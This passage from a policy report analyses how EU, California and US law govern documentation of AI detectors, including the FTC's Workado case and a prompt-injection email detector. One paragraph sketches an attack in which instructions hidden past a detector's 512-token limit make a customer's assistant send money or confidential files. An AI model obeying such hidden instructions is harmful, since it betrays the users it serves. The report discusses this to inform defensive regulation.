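The Commission's code of practice, a voluntary guide to compliance, includes a Model Documentation Form that combines the two sets. According to Chae and colleagues, the form covers training data, capabilities and limitations, copyright, and intended use. Companies that sign the code also agree to answer developers' requests for further information, and the code encourages them to consider publishing some of what they document. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, following the code doesn't create a legal presumption that a company complies. Only an official technical standard could do that, and the Commission hasn't yet requested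 one for these models.

### The open-source exemption

Providers of general-purpose models don't have to prepare either set of documents if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its parameters, architecture and instructions for use. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

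To qualify for the exemption, a model's licence must allow anyone to use, modify and share the model. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that permit only research or that restrict companies above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licence has such a user limit, so its general-purpose Llama models don't qualify. Most of Alibaba's Qwen models have the Apache 2.0 licence, which does. In the count of the 500 most-downloaded models, Meta's model cards had many safety keywords and Qwen's had few, so the exemption covers some of the models whose documentation most needs improving.

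Article 53's documentation duties also don't apply to most people who fine-tune models. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that means further training on about 5 trillion. A hobbyist who fine-tunes on 20,000 examples uses far less. The original developer's documents describe the original model, and below that threshold nobody has a duty under Article 53 to describe how fine-tuning changed it.

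For smaller open-source models and other components, the Act only encourages documentation. Recital 89, in the Act's non-binding introduction, says that developers should be encouraged to adopt common practices such as model cards. *Responsible AI in Open Ecosystems* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2024) describes the recital as strong support for documentation. The paper's count of models with documented risks dates from before the Act entered into force, so it can't show whether the recital has had any effect.

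One part of the Act does apply to free uploads. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended to produce such material, and systems that foreseeably produce it and lack adequate safeguards. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), mentions content filters and prompt guardrails as possible safeguards. A developer who adds a filter like Falconsai's to an image generator now has a legal reason to ask how many explicit images the filter misses, but Falconsai's model card doesn't give that number.

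### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission couldn't fine providers of general-purpose models in the first year the rules applied. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand their documents, test their models, require them to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can also fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

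The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed several parts of the Act. They didn't postpone the duties for general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. However, models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, including many older ones that people still download, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Instructions for high-risk systems

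The AI Act's most demanding documentation rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants, assess students or control safety functions in medical devices. Under Article 13, the provider must give the organisations that use the system instructions covering:

- its intended purpose
- its tested accuracy, and known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it
- uses and foreseeable misuses that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
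- its performance for particular groups of people, where appropriate
- the kind of input data it needs
- how people should oversee it

A provider who followed this list would write a substantive limitations section. "May produce errors" wouldn't satisfy the second item, because the provider must explain what reduces accuracy. The Act also requires high-risk systems to resist attacks by outsiders, including inputs designed to make a model fail. The provider must document the protective measures for the authorities. That documentation overlaps with a threat model but covers only attacks on the system itself, and a detector's buyer also needs to know which attacks on other systems the detector should stop.

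These rules probably wouldn't apply to the company in the example. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include screening email for prompt injection, and recital 55 states that components used solely for cybersecurity shouldn't count as safety components of critical infrastructure. The rules could apply if the company sold universities a detector of AI-written text, because the list includes systems that detect prohibited behaviour by students during tests. It's unclear whether that covers an essay written at home, but a detector for supervised exams would very likely be high-risk.

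These rules don't apply yet. The Omnibus moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's list, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A main reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines and published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026.

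Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If a company starts selling an exam detector to private universities in 2027 and never changes its design, it may never have to write the instructions.

### A duty to disclose failure modes

The Omnibus also added an explicit duty to disclose failures. If a company buys an ordinary AI system and turns it into a high-risk one, for example by adapting a general text classifier to sort job applications, the buyer becomes the provider of the high-risk system. The new Article 25(2) requires the original provider to tell the buyer about "known limitations and failure modes", supply technical documentation and give access for testing. Breaking this rule can lead to a fine.

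The rule has large gaps, though:

- The information goes to one buyer and doesn't have to appear on a public card.
- The original provider only has to disclose failures it already knows about, so a provider that never tested the system has little to report.
- The duty disappears if the provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn the system into a high-risk one.

The last gap may be the most important, because a developer can avoid any obligation to buyers by copying one sentence into every card. In the 2022 count, popular cards already contained disclaimers more often than descriptions of actual faults, and this rule gives companies another reason to write disclaimers.

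European Union law normally requires suppliers of parts for high-risk systems to agree in writing on what information they will provide. It exempts anyone who shares free and open-source components other than general-purpose models, so a hobbyist who shares a detector this way doesn't have to help a company that sells it for a high-risk use. The company has to run any missing tests itself.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

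The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets security rules for "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. It suits the example better than the AI Act because it covers ordinary commercial software regardless of training compute.

The company's product is a program that reads incoming email, so the CRA almost certainly covers it. A bare model file is a harder case because the CRA defines software as computer code, whereas a model's parameters are a long list of numbers that other code loads. The CRA also covers software components sold separately, and a repository usually contains configuration files and sometimes code. A company that sells the parameters alone could argue that they aren't software, but it would be taking a considerable legal risk.

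The company's duties to its customers can also depend heavily on how it delivers the detector, even when the detector's weaknesses are the same. If customers send their email to the company's website for checking and install nothing, the service is generally outside the CRA, which covers remote processing only as part of a product.

Annex II lists the information that users of the installed program must receive. This includes the intended purpose, the product's security properties, a contact for reporting vulnerabilities, and the date when security support ends. The most important item for a detector is any known or foreseeable circumstance of normal use or foreseeable misuse that could lead to significant cybersecurity risks.

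Suppose the company knows that its detector reads only the first 512 tokens of an email. An attacker can then hide instructions past that point, and the customer's assistant will follow them. This is a foreseeable circumstance of normal use, and the risk is significant if the assistant can send money or confidential files. On a plain reading of the law, the company must disclose the limit. The same applies to a detector sold in Germany that misses most attacks in German.

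The CRA also comes closest to requiring a threat model. A manufacturer must assess its product's cybersecurity risks, taking into account the product's intended use, its operating environment and the assets that need protection. That assessment covers much of what a threat model should contain, but it goes into the technical file for the authorities, and customers have no right to see it.

The CRA sets stricter checks for some security products. Manufacturers of intrusion detection and prevention systems, which are on its list of important products, generally need an outside assessment. That category was written with network attacks in mind, and it isn't clear whether it includes a program that looks for malicious instructions in text. If it does, an outside assessor would examine the company's documentation before the product went on sale.

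The hobbyist has none of these duties. The CRA applies to products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, and sharing open-source software without earning money from it doesn't count as one. The hobbyist would lose this exemption by charging for the detector or by selling technical support for more than it costs to provide. Hosting the detector on an open repository doesn't by itself make Hugging Face responsible for it as a seller.

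The company can't blame the hobbyist for a weakness. A manufacturer must take due care when it uses other people's components in a product, including free ones, and must report any vulnerability it finds in them to whoever maintains them. If companies followed this rule, hobbyists would receive test results they couldn't have produced themselves and could add them to their model cards.

Most of the CRA, including the rules on user information, applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours. An attack that evades a detector might count as an exploited vulnerability, since it exploits a weakness in the product. But every detector misses some attacks, and reporting each one would be pointless, so the rule probably makes sense only for a weakness that attackers use repeatedly.

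Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, a high-risk system that meets the relevant requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. This saves companies from proving the same thing twice but gives users no additional information.

### California's frontier law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies only to developers who use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. The detector's fine-tuning would have needed 13 billion times as many operations to reach that threshold. Probably only a handful of models had reached it when the law took effect, so the law covers almost no models on public hubs.

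The law also generally does not cover fine-tuned versions of very large models. The compute used in the original training run counts towards a model's total, but the duties fall on a developer who used, or planned to use, that much compute.

Even for models it covers, the law requires little that would help someone choose a detector. A developer must publish a report with the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. That definition excludes the harm from a detector that misses most attacks on a company's email.

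### The Workado order

The most relevant US case concerns a detector from Hugging Face. Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool meant to recognise AI-written text. It advertised 98.3% accuracy and charged $49 a month for unlimited use. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused it of deceptive advertising in a complaint dated 21 August 2025, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*.

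Workado used a RoBERTa detector that Sivesind and Winje had made for their bachelor's thesis, and did no training or fine-tuning of its own. Sivesind and Winje had trained the model on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado claimed that its tool had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia and essays, and could recognise text from several other AI models. Its customers mostly wanted to check marketing copy.

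The students had also tested their model on non-academic text and published the results. According to the FTC, the best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of AI-written texts. The next table uses these figures to estimate how often the model wrongly flagged human writing, assuming that half of the texts in each test were AI-written and that the two non-academic figures come from the same test.

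| Test | Accuracy | AI-written texts caught | Human texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research abstracts | 98.2% | 99.7% | about 3.3% |
| Non-academic text | 74.5% | 53.2% | about 4.2% |

The false alarms barely changed, but the share of AI-written texts that the model missed rose from 0.3% to 46.8%. A marketer checking whether copy would pass as human would often get the wrong answer. A teacher would miss nearly half of the AI-written essays but would rarely accuse an honest student.

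The complaint describes the tool as "barely better than a coin toss" at recognising AI-written marketing text. The comparison is fair for AI-written text, but a coin toss would also flag half of all human writing. An FTC press release from April 2025 makes a clearer mistake by giving 53% as the tool's accuracy on general text, when that figure is its recall.

### What the students' documentation said

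Sivesind and Winje's project card covers 12 detectors. It states that the academic detectors were trained only on research abstracts, and it labels their scores "in-domain", meaning the test texts were the same kind as the training texts. An expert would see that as a clear warning. But the card has no limitations section, and for the academic detectors it reports only the high scores on abstracts. It links to the thesis and to a separate page of test results.

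The students had found the failure case and made it public, but the card lacked the one sentence needed to tell visitors that the detector missed almost half of other kinds of AI-written text. The card also lists detectors trained on a mixture of abstracts and Wikipedia articles. These might have suited Workado's customers better, although marketing copy differs from both.

Workado could have known all this. The edit history of *roberta-academic-detector* (andreas122001, 2023) shows that the model had a card by May 2023, and the earliest advertisements the FTC captured date from October 2023.

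The FTC's final order prohibits Workado from making claims about how well its AI detectors work unless it has reliable evidence at the time, but it doesn't ban the product. Workado must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement, and file compliance reports for several years. The commissioners approved the order 3–0.

The FTC took no action against the students, who had sold nothing and had published their poor results. If the company in the example advertises "99% of attacks stopped", it needs evidence for the kind of email its customers receive, and a score copied from the hobbyist's card is not enough. Skipping tests doesn't exempt the company, because the FTC treats a claim without evidence as deceptive even if nobody has shown it to be false.

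The law is much weaker against omissions. If the company sold its detector as "AI-powered email protection" and gave no figures, the FTC would have a harder case. Leaving out an important fact can also be deceptive, but the agency would have to show that the omission misled customers.

### Which duties apply to the detector

| Law | Hobbyist's free upload | Company's paid product | Requires a threat model? | Requires failure cases? |
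|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | No duty | No duty | Only adversarial testing, for the largest models | General understanding of limitations |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | No duty | Instructions from December 2027, if sold for a use such as exam monitoring | Partly, for attacks on the system itself | Yes, known causes of lower accuracy |
| AI Act, Article 25(2) | No duty | Only if a buyer makes the system high-risk and the company hasn't ruled this out | No | Yes, but only to that buyer |
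| Cyber Resilience Act | No duty | User information from December 2027, if customers install the program | Partly, in a file for the authorities | Yes, if they create significant security risks |
| California's frontier law | No duty | No duty | No | No |
| US law on deceptive advertising | No duty unless used to sell something | Evidence for every performance claim | No | Only if leaving them out would mislead |

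In December 2026, the company's main duties are to have evidence for its claims and to report exploited vulnerabilities. From December 2027, it must also warn EU customers about serious weaknesses. None of these laws requires the hobbyist to document any limitations or the company to give its customers a full threat model.

### The case for new duties

The argument for regulation is strongest for companies that sell safety tools. Customers can't see the attacks that a detector misses, so a poor detector won't reliably lose customers to better ones. The seller can measure its detector's weaknesses far more easily than each customer can. Enforcement after the sale is also slow. Workado made its accuracy claims until June 2024, and the final complaint came 14 months later.

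A short, useful rule could require anyone who sells a detector or content filter to state its recall and false positive rate at the threshold customers will use, where the test data came from, and which attacks or languages it doesn't cover. Sellers that have tested their products properly already have this information, and the purpose of the rule would be to make the others run the tests.

Recall depends heavily on the choice of test data, as the tests of Protect AI's detector showed. Sellers would choose an easy test if the law let them, and developers could train on any public test it named. A rule would therefore also need to cover overlap between training and test data, and regulators would need private tests for spot checks.

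Many uploaders have no visible link to an institution, and a regulator may not be able to find them. Placing duties on hubs would avoid this problem, because a regulator can easily find Hugging Face. A hub could also apply one rule to millions of pages at once. The EU's Digital Services Act currently requires hosting services to let people report illegal content, but a model card that omits limitations isn't illegal, so reporting one would achieve nothing.

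### The case against

Cost is the most common objection. Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act already requires too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo describes the Omnibus changes as mostly cosmetic and concludes that they only give the EU more time. The Omnibus lets small and medium-sized companies use a simplified form for technical documentation, but they still have to do the testing. A new law for detectors would apply on top of the AI Act, the CRA and consumer law, and a small company might spend more on working out which rules apply than on testing its product.

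Longer documents can also inform readers less well. Chae and colleagues cite legal research finding that compulsory disclosures can crowd out more useful information and favour large companies over small ones. If a detector's card began with four pages of legal text, fewer people would reach the sentence about the 512-token limit. This is a good reason to limit a rule to a few facts, but it doesn't justify withholding them.

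The objections are much stronger for volunteers. Chakraborti and colleagues note that thorough evaluation takes time and money from small communities, which may also fear losing users if they have to disclose risks. A hobbyist who earns nothing from a model and could be fined for a poor card can easily stop uploading. Nobody knows how many would. The students' detector is an example of what could be lost. The students published a free model and an honest test of where it failed, and the FTC used that test against a company that had ignored it.

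Enforcement against volunteers would also be weak. An anonymous uploader may live outside the EU, use a false name and earn nothing from the model. The AI Act requires non-EU providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, but exempts most providers of open-source models. Fines would therefore reach only careful developers who use their real names.

Making hubs responsible would solve the problem of finding someone to hold accountable, but a hub can't tell whether a stated limitation is true without testing the model. If hubs were liable for false or missing limitations, their safest response would be to delete obscure models in bulk, including many harmless ones. A duty to label pages where the uploader has stated no limitations would avoid this, since software can check for an empty section and the hub wouldn't have to verify the contents. Uploaders could still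 easily avoid the label by writing a vague sentence.

A legal definition of "safety tool" would create a loophole, because a developer could avoid the duty by calling a detector a "text classifier". sahilchat's failed detector has no description, so only its name suggests what it is for. Companies that sell detectors can't hide a product's purpose as easily, because they have to tell customers what it does. They also have names, revenue and contracts that a regulator can trace. A narrow duty on these companies therefore looks more useful and easier to enforce than a general duty on everyone who uploads a detector.
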